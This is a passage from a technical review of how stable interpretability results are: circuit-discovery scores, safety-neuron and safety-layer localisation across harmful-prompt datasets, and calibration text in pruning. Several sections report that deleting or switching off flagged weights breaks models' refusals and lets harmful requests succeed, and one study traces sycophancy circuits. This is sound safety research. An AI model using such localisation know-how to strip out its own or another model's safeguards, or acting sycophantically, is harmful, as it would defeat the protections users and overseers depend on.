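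EAP-IG multiplies A's total movement of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3 to get a score of 1.11. It gives B a score of 1, so it wrongly ranks A above B. CEAP gives A a score of 2/3 and B a score of 1, which are their true contributions.

Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP gives one branch a larger absolute score than another exactly when patching the first would change the output more. EAP-IG does not have this property. The theorem is relevant to transformers because the residual stream is a sum of this kind, but the guarantee does not extend to later layers, which transform the sum in more complicated ways. The theorem also concerns only a single pair of inputs, so it does not imply that CEAP's lists will vary less from one sample to the next.

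To test this, the researchers started with about 10,000 prompts for each of the three tasks and drew four subsets of 1,000, without replacement. Four subsets give four circuits and six pairs to compare. They did this for four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B) and for a range of circuit sizes. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's in some settings and about equally in others. Their main example of a gain is GPT-2 XL on subject-verb agreement. They plot the overlaps as curves and do not give an average improvement.

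A method could score perfectly on overlap by choosing the same edges for every task. Wu and colleagues therefore also checked how closely the circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour, and found that CEAP did about as well as EAP-IG. So where CEAP was more stable, it was not because it picked irrelevant edges.

CEAP can only remove noise that the approximation adds, so real differences in how the model processes different prompts remain. Even the exact effects that Méloux and colleagues measured had a standard deviation of about half their mean.

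The test by Wu and colleagues also kept each sentence template separate, so the mix of templates could not change between draws. Safety auditors could similarly take a fixed number of prompts from each category of harm. A purely random draw of 128 prompts might contain 10 requests about weapons one time and 20 the next, and if the average score differs between categories, this adds variance that fixed numbers would remove.

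### How many prompts are enough

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, varied the sample size. They looked for "expert neurons" in GPT-2, meaning neurons whose activity distinguishes sentences about a concept, such as "cat", from other sentences. They scored each neuron by how well it detected the concept (the area under its precision-recall curve) and kept those above a threshold. For each concept they used 100 to 500 sentences that contained it and 1,000 or 2,000 that did not, and repeated every combination with eight random draws.

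The overlap between draws was about 0.8. It rose with every increase in the number of concept sentences, but the gains were small beyond 300, and 400 did almost as well as 500. The formula predicts roughly this pattern because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n. Going from 100 to 300 sentences cuts it by 42%, while going from 400 to 500 cuts it by only 11%.

Increasing the number of other sentences from 1,000 to 2,000 had the opposite effect, with the overlap falling at high thresholds and varying more between draws. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more likely to include sentences related to the concept, such as a sentence about dogs that also mentions cats, or that it activates more neurons with several meanings.

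The scoring rule may also be partly responsible. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and it falls when more harmless sentences can set off a false alarm. The same neuron therefore scores lower with 2,000 harmless sentences, so an auditor who enlarges the harmless set but keeps the threshold at 0.9 also makes the test stricter.

The figure of 300 may not apply to other behaviors. The word "cat" is simple to detect, and a neuron that detects it may do so in nearly every sentence that contains it. Refusal probably varies more between prompts, and the number of prompts needed grows with the square of that variation. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, the overlap between repeated runs also rose steadily with the number of images.

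Pruning research offers some evidence on larger language models. In *Zeroth-Order Adaptive Neuron Alignment Based Pruning without Re-Training*, Cunegatti, Custode and Iacca (2024) pruned five models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, using three random draws of calibration text from C4, a large collection of web pages. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

With 60% of the weights deleted, redrawing the prompts hardly changed perplexity. On one test set, perplexity was 9.5 ± 0.1 (standard deviation across draws) for the first-generation Llama 7B and 16.2 ± 0.1 for OPT-6.7B. At 70%, it was 22.7 ± 2.3 for Llama and 105.5 ± 60.7 for OPT, but Llama-2 7B varied little, at 23.7 ± 0.3. The spread grew further at 80% and again depended on the model.

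A likely reason is that at 60% the model can do without the weights near the cut-off, so it doesn't matter much which of them the method deletes. At higher levels the cut-off passes through weights that the model needs. These figures do not show how similar the lists of deleted weights were, because two quite different lists could produce the same perplexity.

### Recent results on larger models

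*CircuitSteer* (2026) covers behaviours closer to those that safety audits examine. The researchers looked for circuits behind toxic text and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They drew the contrasting examples twice from fixed pools, and the overlap between the two sets of edges was 0.765 for toxicity and 0.579 for sycophancy. Each figure comes from a single comparison, so the difference between the two behaviours may be due to chance.

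The overlap was higher when they compared nodes, the parts that the edges connect, at 0.861 for toxicity and 0.622 for sycophancy. *CircuitKIT* (2026) also reports high overlap for nodes, with EAP-IG's lists averaging 0.80 to 0.92 over three random seeds in all twelve combinations of model and task. A node can stay on the list even if some of its edges drop off, so auditors can expect more stable results for whole attention heads than for single connections, although claims about whole heads are less specific.

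Some low overlaps reflect a change in the list's length more than in its contents. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits from three random seeds using the usual overlap and the share of the smaller circuit that also appears in the larger one. On IOI, the median overlap was only 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit was inside the larger. Both figures would hold if the larger circuit had about 1.7 times as many edges, in which case the runs differ mainly in how many edges they include. (The method also trains the model further, so the seeds may have changed more than the prompts.) An auditor who sees a low overlap should check for this, since a list that gains or loses its lowest-ranked entries is much less worrying than one whose top entries change.

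*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) offers evidence that redrawing the prompts is a minor problem compared with other choices. Mahale varied seven parts of a circuit analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small, including the scoring method, the evaluation metric and the random seed, which selects the prompts in his set-up. He turned each of the 7,561 circuits into a short statement that a company might file with a regulator, such as that the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers.

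Two analyses picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The figure was 73.1% for pairs that used the same seed, so fixing the prompts made almost no difference. It was 59.4% for pairs that used the same evaluation metric. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found that, on fixed data, changing how EAP-IG combined and patched its scores could reduce the overlap to 0.086, far below any of their bootstrap averages.

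Mahale's result suggests that an auditor who redraws the prompts a hundred times but tries only one metric will underestimate the uncertainty. It does not show that the lists stay the same when the prompts change, because his statements include only a range of layers and a rough size, and many edges can change without affecting either. The other six choices also still varied among pairs with the same seed.

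Even where resampling variance is modest, auditors need to measure it before they can interpret any other comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used ACDC, an automated method, to extract circuits from inputs in different frequency bands. The average overlap between circuits from the same band differed by at most 0.032 from the average overlap between circuits from different bands. With one run per band, the researchers could easily have mistaken ordinary noise for an effect of frequency. Similarly, if lists from two harmful datasets overlap by 0.5, that would suggest a difference between the datasets when two draws from a single dataset overlap by 0.9, but it could be mostly resampling noise when they overlap by 0.55.

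## Changing the dataset of harmful prompts

When an auditor replaces one set of harmful prompts with another, the list of flagged components changes partly by chance, as it would with any new sample, and partly because the new prompts differ in subject and style. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much safety regions depend on the dataset, applying each of four published methods to ten datasets and comparing the results.

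Li and colleagues set three criteria for a safety region. Changing the region should change how the model responds to harmful requests, and it should leave the model's other abilities alone. Researchers should also find the same region whichever safety dataset they use, a property they call convergent identifiability. Earlier papers had tested the first two criteria, at least to some extent, but not whether the region stays the same across datasets.

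A method that fully had this property would give the same list for every dataset, and the overlap would be exactly 1. No method that averages over 128 prompts could achieve that, since even two draws from the same source give different lists. The more useful measures are how far the overlap falls below 1 and how much of that shortfall comes from the change of dataset.

### Four methods and ten datasets

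Li and colleagues count SNIP and Wanda, which score individual weights, as one method. SafeNeuron flags whole rows and columns of a matrix. SafeLayer, from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, flags consecutive layers. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) flags weights inside LoRA matrices, which are small matrices added to a model and trained while its own weights stay frozen.

For each of these methods except SafeLayer, the researchers used ten datasets of equal size, each covering many kinds of harm. One came from the method's original paper (AdvBench for SNIP and Wanda). They sampled the other nine from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers labeled by kind and severity of harm. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 13 billion weights.

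| Method | Prompts per dataset | Cut-off | Ten-way overlap | After removing the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 128 | top 1% to 9% | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 128 | top 1% to 9% | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 200 | top 1,000 or 2,000 in a matrix, on every query | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 2,000 | top 20% | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset rather than a universal safety mechanism, but the design of their test weakens that conclusion. Nine of the ten datasets are random draws from one collection, so in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, both lists come from the same source. For NLSR, this is true of all 45 pairs, because its original dataset also came from PKU-SafeRLHF. A good part of the disagreement between lists could therefore be resampling variance.

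The overlap depends more on the cut-off than on the model. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ten-way overlap rises from 0.29 at the top 1% to 0.42 at the top 9%, and the figures for Llama-2-13B-Chat are almost the same. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without its cut-off.

Wanda's lead over SNIP is expected from its formula, and the format of the datasets probably adds to it. Each request is paired with a very short refusal, and Wanda scores only the response, so the text it scores is nearly the same in all ten datasets.

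The researchers also redrew the AdvBench sample five times. The ten-way overlap hardly changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.006. The AdvBench list itself may still have changed considerably, because the other nine lists stayed fixed and an overlap computed over millions of flagged weights can stay the same while many individual weights join or leave the list.

NLSR's figure of 0.01 on Mistral-7B stands out in the table, but it may have little to do with the prompts. LoRA writes a change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, and many different pairs have the same product. If Li and colleagues trained new LoRA matrices for each dataset, as the sample size of 2,000 suggests, two runs could have changed the model in the same way but with the large numbers in different places in the thin matrices. The lists would then differ even though the models behaved alike.

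### What a ten-way figure means

Suppose each audit flags the same 60 components plus 40 drawn at random from a pool of 100 borderline ones. Two audits then share the 60 fixed components and, on average, 16 borderline ones. That makes 76 shared components out of 124 flagged by at least one audit, an overlap of about 0.61.

With ten audits, the chance that a given borderline component appears on every list is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. The chance that it appears on at least one is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. The ten lists therefore share only the 60 fixed components, out of about 159 that appear somewhere, and the ten-way overlap is about 0.38. This overlap is lower than before, even though the audits are just as consistent, because a single omission removes a component from the intersection and a single appearance adds it to the union.

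The same ten-way overlap can also come from lists with no fixed core of components. If each component independently has a 91% chance of appearing on each list, the ten-way overlap is again about 0.38, but the pairwise overlap is 0.83. A reader needs both figures to tell the two cases apart.

For lists of equal length, the ten-way overlap sets lower and upper limits on the share of each list that appears on all ten. SNIP's overlap of 0.29 on Llama-2-7B-Chat puts that share between 31% and 80%. The share is lowest if the remaining components each appear on nine lists, and highest if they each appear on only one. Wanda's overlap of 0.57 at the same cut-off gives a range of 60% to 93%, so most of each Wanda list is the same across all ten datasets, although "low to moderate overlap" might suggest otherwise.

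Sampling noise alone can also produce ten-way overlaps as low as SNIP's. In the bell-curve model where two draws of 128 prompts overlap by 0.54, ten draws have a ten-way overlap of about 0.18, which is below SNIP's lowest figure of 0.28. Real scores won't follow this model closely, but the comparison shows that the ten-way overlaps alone don't establish that the dataset has any effect.

### Removing the utility region

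Subtracting the components that matter for harmless prompts lowered the overlap for every method. With a safety cut-off of 1% and a utility cut-off of 2% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, SNIP's ten-way overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18 and Wanda's from 0.57 to 0.27. SafeNeuron's fell from 0.62 to 0.16 on the same model.

Some of this fall is automatic, but its size shows that much of Wanda's and SafeNeuron's large lead over SNIP in consistency came from components that the model also uses for harmless requests. After the subtraction, Wanda's lead is smaller and SafeNeuron's is gone.

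An auditor faces a tradeoff between the full lists, which are fairly stable but contain many components that have little to do with safety in particular, and the subtracted lists, which are more specific but much less stable.

### Does the order of the datasets matter?

The clearest evidence that the source matters beyond chance comes from a test in which Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time. They used SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and computed the overlap after removing the utility region. When they started with the original dataset and added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples, the overlap seemed to settle, with the ninth sample lowering it by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order and added the original dataset last, that step lowered the overlap by 23.7%.

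Both orders end with the same ten lists, so the final overlap is 0.19 either way. The nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples must therefore have had an overlap of about 0.25 among themselves, before the list from another source was added. Most of the drop from 1 to 0.19 comes from redrawing prompts within a single collection and requiring nine lists to agree.

Changing the source of the prompts still has a separate effect. In the pairwise comparison, the original dataset's list overlapped with each PKU-SafeRLHF list by at least 0.10 less than any two PKU-SafeRLHF lists overlapped with each other. The number of lists can't explain this gap, because the comparison treats every pair alike. Li and colleagues found similar patterns with the other methods and models.

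The two sources are fairly similar. The researchers converted each request to a vector with a model that places texts of similar meaning close together, averaged the vectors for each dataset, and measured the cosine similarity between the averages. The nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples were nearly identical to one another by this measure, and the original dataset differed from them only slightly. But the averages don't capture every difference between datasets, which might also vary in the length of their requests or in how openly the requests state a harmful purpose.

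The test also provides evidence about whether a stable core exists. If every flagged neuron had the same probability p of making each list, each new dataset would multiply the number shared by all lists by p. The last sample reduced that number by only 3.3%, which would imply that p is about 0.97 and the ten-way overlap about 0.7, but the actual overlap was 0.19. The neurons must therefore differ greatly in how reliably the method selects them, with some on nearly every list and many others on only a few. This pattern is consistent with a stable core that has no sharp boundary. But part of the core found with one source disappeared when the researchers added a second, and they had no third source to test whether the core would shrink again.

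### One kind of harm at a time

In another experiment, Li and colleagues built datasets that each contained a single kind of harm. They used five kinds for SNIP and Wanda: cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence. They used twelve for SafeNeuron, including copyright violations, mental manipulation and white-collar crime. They could not find enough examples to include NLSR.

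They then asked whether datasets with similar subjects give similar lists. For SNIP and Wanda, the correlation between the similarity of two datasets and the overlap of their lists, after removing the utility region, ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron it was only 0.12 to 0.28. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.)

The evidence is good for Wanda but weaker for SNIP. Five datasets give only ten pairs, and SNIP's correlations of 0.51 to 0.55 on Llama-2-7B-Chat had p-values of 0.10 to 0.13, so they could easily be due to chance. On the 13-billion-weight model, SNIP's p-values were 0.03, and Wanda's were 0.01 on both models. Even these p-values are probably too low, because each dataset appears in four of the ten pairs, which means the pairs are not independent.

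Li and colleagues suggest that SafeNeuron may depend more on patterns inside the model than on the subject of the prompts. That would be a strength, but noise could produce the same result. A few odd queries can change SafeNeuron's list whatever the subject, which would weaken any correlation with subject matter.

The Wanda result matters for an auditor who calibrates on requests about drugs and then makes a claim about refusals in general. A mixed dataset avoids the most obvious version of this problem, but the proportions of the mixture still affect which components the audit flags.

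### Layers that are easy to find and hard to delimit

Li and colleagues could not identify safety regions with SafeLayer. The first of the method's two stages looks for evidence that safety layers exist by comparing the vectors that a model computes for pairs of questions. In early layers, the vectors for a harmless question and a harmful one are about as similar as those for two harmless questions. In the middle layers, a gap in similarity opens between the two kinds of pair, and it later levels off.

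The researchers repeated this stage with 100 harmful questions from the original paper and with nine new samples. In Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Phi-3, all ten datasets gave much the same curves. The divergence began and levelled off at about the same depths each time.

The second stage tries to locate the edges of the region. It multiplies the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refuses. It then extends the range one layer at a time. In most of the models, the upper edge is where refusals peak.

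Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original result at this stage. The original code for classifying refusals was not available, so they tried keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed well with a human rater, but neither method reproduced the number of refusals that the original paper reported for the unmodified Llama 2 model. The peaks also moved with two new sets of alarming-sounding questions. They were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama 2, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 for Llama 3.

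The failure to reproduce the refusal counts comes from the original experiment or its documentation, not the choice of dataset. The positions of the peaks, however, do change with the dataset. An auditor could therefore reasonably report that this kind of model begins to separate harmful from harmless requests in its middle layers, but should not claim that the safety region ends at layer 16.

### The case for localisation

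Changing the flagged components often changed the models' behaviour dramatically, so none of this shows that they are unimportant. When Zhao and colleagues switched off SafeNeuron's neurons in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average success rate of harmful requests rose from 36.7% to 86.5%. This broke the model's safety about as thoroughly as the same change broke that of Llama2-7B-Chat. They also trained only the safety neurons of Llama3-8B-Instruct on 50 examples of refusals, which reduced the average success rate over direct requests and three kinds of attack from 65.5% to 2.0%, with no loss of general ability.

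Similar results support the other methods. Wei and colleagues found that deleting less than 1% of the weights was enough to break the model's safety against adversarial attacks while keeping its accuracy above 0.53. After Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data that included harmful examples, it gave unsafe answers 61.1% of the time on average. Restoring flagged weights in the most damaged layers reduced this to 22.8%. The replacement weights came from a copy with amplified safety training, so some of the gain may be due to the copy rather than to the choice of weights.

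Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, make perhaps the best case for a stable region. They compared models before and after safety training and ranked neurons by how much their activity differed. They then copied the activity of the top 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, from the safety-trained model into the earlier one as it ran. This restored about 90% of the improvement in safety, while copying the activity of random neurons had no effect. They found the neurons with one dataset, and the intervention improved safety on four others.

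When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the lists agreed by more than 95%. That is impressive, but they varied the training, not the dataset used to find the neurons. The success on four other datasets shows that a list found with one dataset works on another, but convergent identifiability requires a second dataset to produce the same list. If many different lists would work, a method's list could succeed on other datasets even though those datasets would produce different lists.

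Li and colleagues accept the evidence from interventions. They describe their work as a diagnosis of consistency "rather than a negation of their demonstrated effectiveness".

### Different papers, different places

Papers that look for a model's safety region disagree even on its rough location, which they should agree on if each model had only one. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention blocks, and that switching off those in the first ten layers was enough to break the model's safety. SafeLayer places the region in the middle layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies the feed-forward blocks, particularly those in layers 8 to 11.

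That paper uses a different kind of evidence. In two pairs of models, it copies weight matrices from a safety-trained model into the version without safety training. Feed-forward matrices transferred much more of the refusal behaviour than attention matrices did. Adding more matrices from the safety-trained model sometimes made the other model refuse less. A component's effect therefore depends on which others are present, and a ranking that scores components one at a time can't capture this.

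Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons that matter for processing a harmful query, which could include recognising that it is harmful, while transplanting matrices tests what produces a refusal. The papers also studied different models. Even so, an overseer who read only one of them would get a confident, specific answer that the others do not support.

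Harmful prompts in different languages also produce different lists of safety neurons. Zhao and colleagues ran their own method on harmful queries in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Typically, less than 30% of one language's safety neurons also appeared on another's list. For lists of equal length, that means an overlap (intersection over union) below 0.18. They take this as evidence that each language has its own safety neurons. That may be right, but without repeated samples of prompts in each language, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is noise.

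### Is there anything separate to find?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, where they looked for directions instead of individual weights. Safety training changes millions of weights together, and one can break the total change into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. The leading directions span a subspace that some defences assume carries the model's safety.

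The researchers trained five Llama and Qwen models further on either maths problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of the new change that lay in the supposed safety subspace. Compared with keeping random directions, this made both the maths training and the harmful training more effective. Next they trained on a mixture that was 20% harmful and removed the part of the change in the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did ability at maths, and removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as well. Any change along the leading directions seems to have a large effect, whatever its purpose.

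They also compared the models' activations on 5,000 maths problems with those on two collections of harmful prompts. The activations on the two harmful collections were not always closer to each other than to those on the maths problems. This suggests that what harmful datasets have in common is a small part of what the model computes on them, which is relevant to an auditor who switches from one to another.

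Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is highly entangled with general learning. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they listed the neurons involved in safety and those involved in helpfulness, with about 15,000 neurons appearing on both lists. When they ran a safety-trained model with those shared neurons set to their activity levels in a helpfulness-trained model, it became more helpful and less safe. The same neurons therefore serve both purposes, but at different levels of activity.

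But the evidence doesn't establish that no separate subspace exists. Wei and colleagues computed directions from the model's outputs on harmful requests and excluded those that overlapped with the directions for harmless requests. Deleting only the few remaining directions from the model raised the success rate of plain harmful requests to 71%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at 0.58, the same as the original model's. So at least one method finds directions that matter much more for safety than for the tasks tested. Ponkshe and colleagues took their directions from the changes made in training and compared the largest ones, which could easily miss a small direction that controls refusal.

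### Three explanations

Li and colleagues leave open whether no well-defined safety region exists or current methods are too unreliable to find one. If none exists, the parts of the model that produce a refusal may vary with the request, or other parts may take over when some are frozen. They also mention a middle possibility, that the region exists but has no precise boundary.

Noise clearly accounts for much of the disagreement between lists of flagged components. Lists from nine samples of the same collection differ substantially, and auditors could reduce this variation by using more prompts. But noise can't explain all of the disagreement, because lists from different sources overlap less than lists from the same source, and Wanda's lists vary with the subject of the prompts.

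More of the evidence fits a stable core of flagged components, with changes mostly at the margin. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, at least 60% of each Wanda list appears on all ten lists. SafeNeuron's overlap levels off as samples from one source accumulate, and SafeLayer's first stage gives the same result every time. But much of the core seems to be general-purpose. Removing the utility region leaves a smaller core, which shrinks further when the source changes.

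The view that there is no fixed region is the hardest to reconcile with the interventions. A weaker version, that there is no unique region, is quite plausible. It would explain why Zhao and colleagues could break a model's safety through mostly attention neurons while other researchers restored refusals through feed-forward blocks.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the draw, which requires several draws from each of several independent collections. With only two sources, a component that appears on all ten lists may be part of a general safety mechanism, or it may respond to something that AdvBench and PKU-SafeRLHF have in common. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) still follows the older procedure of Wei and colleagues to find safety neurons, partly because it is so widely used.

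## Changing the domain of the text in pruning studies

Engineers who prune models must choose calibration text, as auditors do. They rank weights with scores such as Wanda and SparseGPT, then delete the lowest-ranked half or more. If the pruned model can no longer write code, the ranking probably put weights it needs for code near the bottom. Pruning studies therefore show auditors roughly what a ranking misses when its calibration text comes from one subject, style or language.

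These studies give only a rough picture of how calibration text would change an audit's results, because most of them measure lost abilities instead of comparing the lists of weights selected with different texts. Their cut-off also differs from an audit's. Deleting 60% of the weights tests the boundary between the bottom 60% and the rest, while an audit might flag only the top 1%. But a weight in the bottom 60% can't also be in the top 1%, so if a model loses its ability to code after pruning with web pages as calibration text, an auditor who used the same score and the same pages would have flagged none of the deleted weights.

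### The first comparisons

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, compressed nine models with four methods. They took calibration text from five sources: C4, news articles, Wikipedia, and two other collections of mostly web pages. They drew ten separate calibration sets of 128 examples from each source and tested the compressed models on 11 tasks, most about commonsense reasoning.

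Average accuracy often varied little with the source of the calibration text. For the first-generation LLaMA 7B pruned with Wanda, it stayed between 52.2% and 52.7%. The widest gap was for Vicuna-7B, a chat model, pruned with SparseGPT. Its accuracy ranged from 52.7% with news articles to 56.3% with one of the web collections.

Williams and Aletras still called the variation substantial, because results on single tasks moved much more than the average. When they pruned Vicuna-7B using ten different draws of news articles, its perplexity barely changed (12.72 ± 0.18), but its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%. The domain stayed the same across draws, so these differences come from the choice of articles. They show that a summary figure can stay stable while a particular ability changes a lot.

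Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, questioned the default use of C4 as calibration data. They pruned half the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B with Wanda and averaged accuracy over nine tasks. Accuracy was 36.6% with C4, 38.2% with the more varied Pile, and 38.7% with a set of simple arithmetic problems.

They also found that calibrating on a task's own data did not reliably preserve performance on that task. When they compared the Pile with data from each of the nine tasks, only one task did best with its own data. This is weak evidence about maths, though, because the unpruned model solved just 5.8% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and so had very little ability to lose.

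The format of the text mattered far more than its subject. When Bandari and colleagues filled each calibration example with GSM8K questions and answers, average accuracy was 38.0%. When each example contained one question followed by padding tokens, accuracy was 20.5%, worse than the 27.8% they got with random letters and digits. Safety prompts are often short, so an auditor who pads them to a common length should exclude the padding when computing the score.

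### More text from the same source does not help

In *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models*, Ji, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used Wanda to prune DCLM-7B, a model whose training data is public. They compared four sources of calibration text, using 20 draws from each. When they deleted under half of the weights, the gap in average accuracy between the best and worst sources was less than 0.1 points. It grew to 0.5 points at 50% and 2.3 points at 60%. At 60%, Wanda did worse with two of the sources than magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text.

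They then varied the number of examples from 64 to 2,048, this time deleting two of every four weights. Average accuracy changed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the results varied less from draw to draw with more examples. Adding examples did not close the gap between sources. With 128 examples, text from the model's own training data gave 62.9% accuracy and Wikipedia gave 61.0%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

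Ji and colleagues concluded that calibration text should resemble the training data. Few developers publish theirs, so the researchers had the model continue short fragments of text and used the output for calibration. This worked slightly better than the real training data. But they measured success by the average score on commonsense and general-knowledge tests, which included no coding or open-ended maths.

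He, Yin and colleagues tested those abilities separately in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*. They pruned half the weights of a Llama 3 chat model with SparseGPT. Calibrating on maths questions instead of Wikipedia text raised maths accuracy from 19.2% to 23.6%, but lowered commonsense accuracy from 41.9% to 39.6% and coding from 15.3% to 14.2%. Calibrating on questions about code raised coding to 19.3% and lowered maths to 16.8%. In this study, calibrating on data from a domain did protect the model's ability in that domain, perhaps because this model was better at maths and code to begin with.

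### What an average hides

In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that calibration text had seemed unimportant largely because researchers averaged the results. They pruned 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and repeated the main runs with eight random seeds. They took calibration text from 15 sources, ranging from web pages to code and maths problems.

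They measured retention, which is the pruned model's score on a test as a percentage of the unpruned model's score. They grouped the tests into general language and knowledge, commonsense, code, and maths. No source of calibration text preserved performance on all four groups. The table gives some of their results for SparseGPT. "Balanced" is an equal mixture of text from four pools, one for each group of tests.

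| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| MetaMath (maths) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Balanced | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

These four choices differed by only 2.85 points in average commonsense accuracy but by 51.9 points in code retention. The commonsense difference was still only 3.5 points when measured as retention.

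Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways an average can hide such effects. One is incomplete coverage. An average over commonsense tests leaves out coding, so it cannot show that a model calibrated on C4 has lost nearly all its ability to code.

The other is cancellation, where gains in some capabilities offset losses in others. This can happen even when the average covers everything. Under Wanda, four single sources (C4, Wikipedia, GSM8K and MetaMath) gave average retention between 34.0% and 34.9%, but they differed by up to 7.2 points on general language, 7.1 on code and 5.7 on maths. Switching from C4 to GSM8K lowered retention by 7.2 points on general language and 2.1 on commonsense, and raised it by 7.1 on code and 5.7 on maths. The net gain is 3.5 points, or less than one point when averaged over the four groups.

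The researchers also tested whether properties of a source predict what it preserves. Of 48 correlations, only one remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Under Wanda, sources that repeated the same four-word sequences more often preserved less of the model's general ability (a rank correlation of −0.79). A correlation across fifteen sources can't establish that repetition is the cause. But calibration sets for refusal tend to be very repetitive, with hundreds of answers that begin in nearly the same way, so auditors have reason to investigate the effect of repetition.

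### SparseGPT and Wanda

The choice of calibration text mattered more under SparseGPT than under Wanda. Across calibration strategies, average retention under SparseGPT ranged from 40.0% with C4 to 58.8% with the balanced mixture, a difference of 18.8 points, compared with 4.4 points under Wanda.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the range is wider because SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights, which gives the calibration text a second way to affect the model. They note that the difference in range does not establish this mechanism, and that testing it would require intervening on each of the two ways separately.

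Some of the difference could also arise because Wanda left little ability to compare at 60% pruning, where even its best result was 38.5%. That can't be the whole explanation, because at 50% pruning the two methods retained about the same amount with C4 (62.1% for SparseGPT and 61.2% for Wanda), yet the range across real text was 17.2 points for SparseGPT and 5.2 for Wanda.

Wanda is sometimes sensitive to the choice of calibration data. On Qwen2.5-7B at 60% sparsity, the balanced mixture beat C4 by 23.9 points under SparseGPT and by 13.9 under Wanda.

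The Wanda result on Qwen is probably the most useful one for auditors. An audit uses only the ranking, and Wanda deletes low-ranked weights without changing the rest. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights, and a loss caused by those adjustments would not be evidence about the ranking. Wanda preserved 8.7% of Qwen's coding ability when calibrated on C4 and 46.1% when calibrated on the balanced mixture. The two pruned models differed only in which weights were deleted, so calibrating on C4 must have placed many weights that matter for code in the bottom 60%.

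### The balanced mixture

The balanced mixture has 128 sequences, the same number as each of the other sources, with 32 from each pool. When SparseGPT pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B, the mixture's lead over C4 grew from 4.6 points with 30% of the weights deleted to 18.8 points with 60% deleted. At 60%, it also beat the best single source, MetaMath, by 8.8 points. On a model with 70 billion weights, its lead over the best single source listed was 5.8 points.

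Each pool mainly improved retention in its own domain. When Xu and colleagues left out the code pool, code retention fell from 52.3% to 19.9%. Leaving out the maths pool reduced maths retention from 37.8% to 18.6%. The exact proportions mattered less. Shifting each share by 15% lowered average retention by at most 1.5 points, while tripling one pool's weight lowered it by 3.4 to 5.2 points.

The balanced mixture still retained less maths ability than MetaMath alone (37.8% compared with 52.2%). Under moderate pruning with Wanda, which deleted 40% of the weights from LLaMA-3.1-8B, the mixture did about as well as C4 and worse than Wikipedia.

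The comparison also favours the mixture because its four pools match the four groups of tests. Xu and colleagues partly address this by testing on a second set of benchmarks, which they had not used to build the mixture. The mixture again beat MetaMath, by 64.4% to 56.6%. But those benchmarks fall into the same four groups, so an ability that nobody thought to include could still disappear unnoticed.

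They also adapted Ji and colleagues' method, in which the model writes its own calibration text. When SparseGPT pruned the model to 60% sparsity using this text, the model retained 84% to 86% of its commonsense ability, about as much as with any other choice of text, but only 19.0% of its coding ability. When they prompted the model to write separate text for each of the four groups and filtered the results, code retention rose to 47.3%. Evidently, text that is typical of a model's overall output can contain too little of a particular domain.

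### Comparing the lists directly

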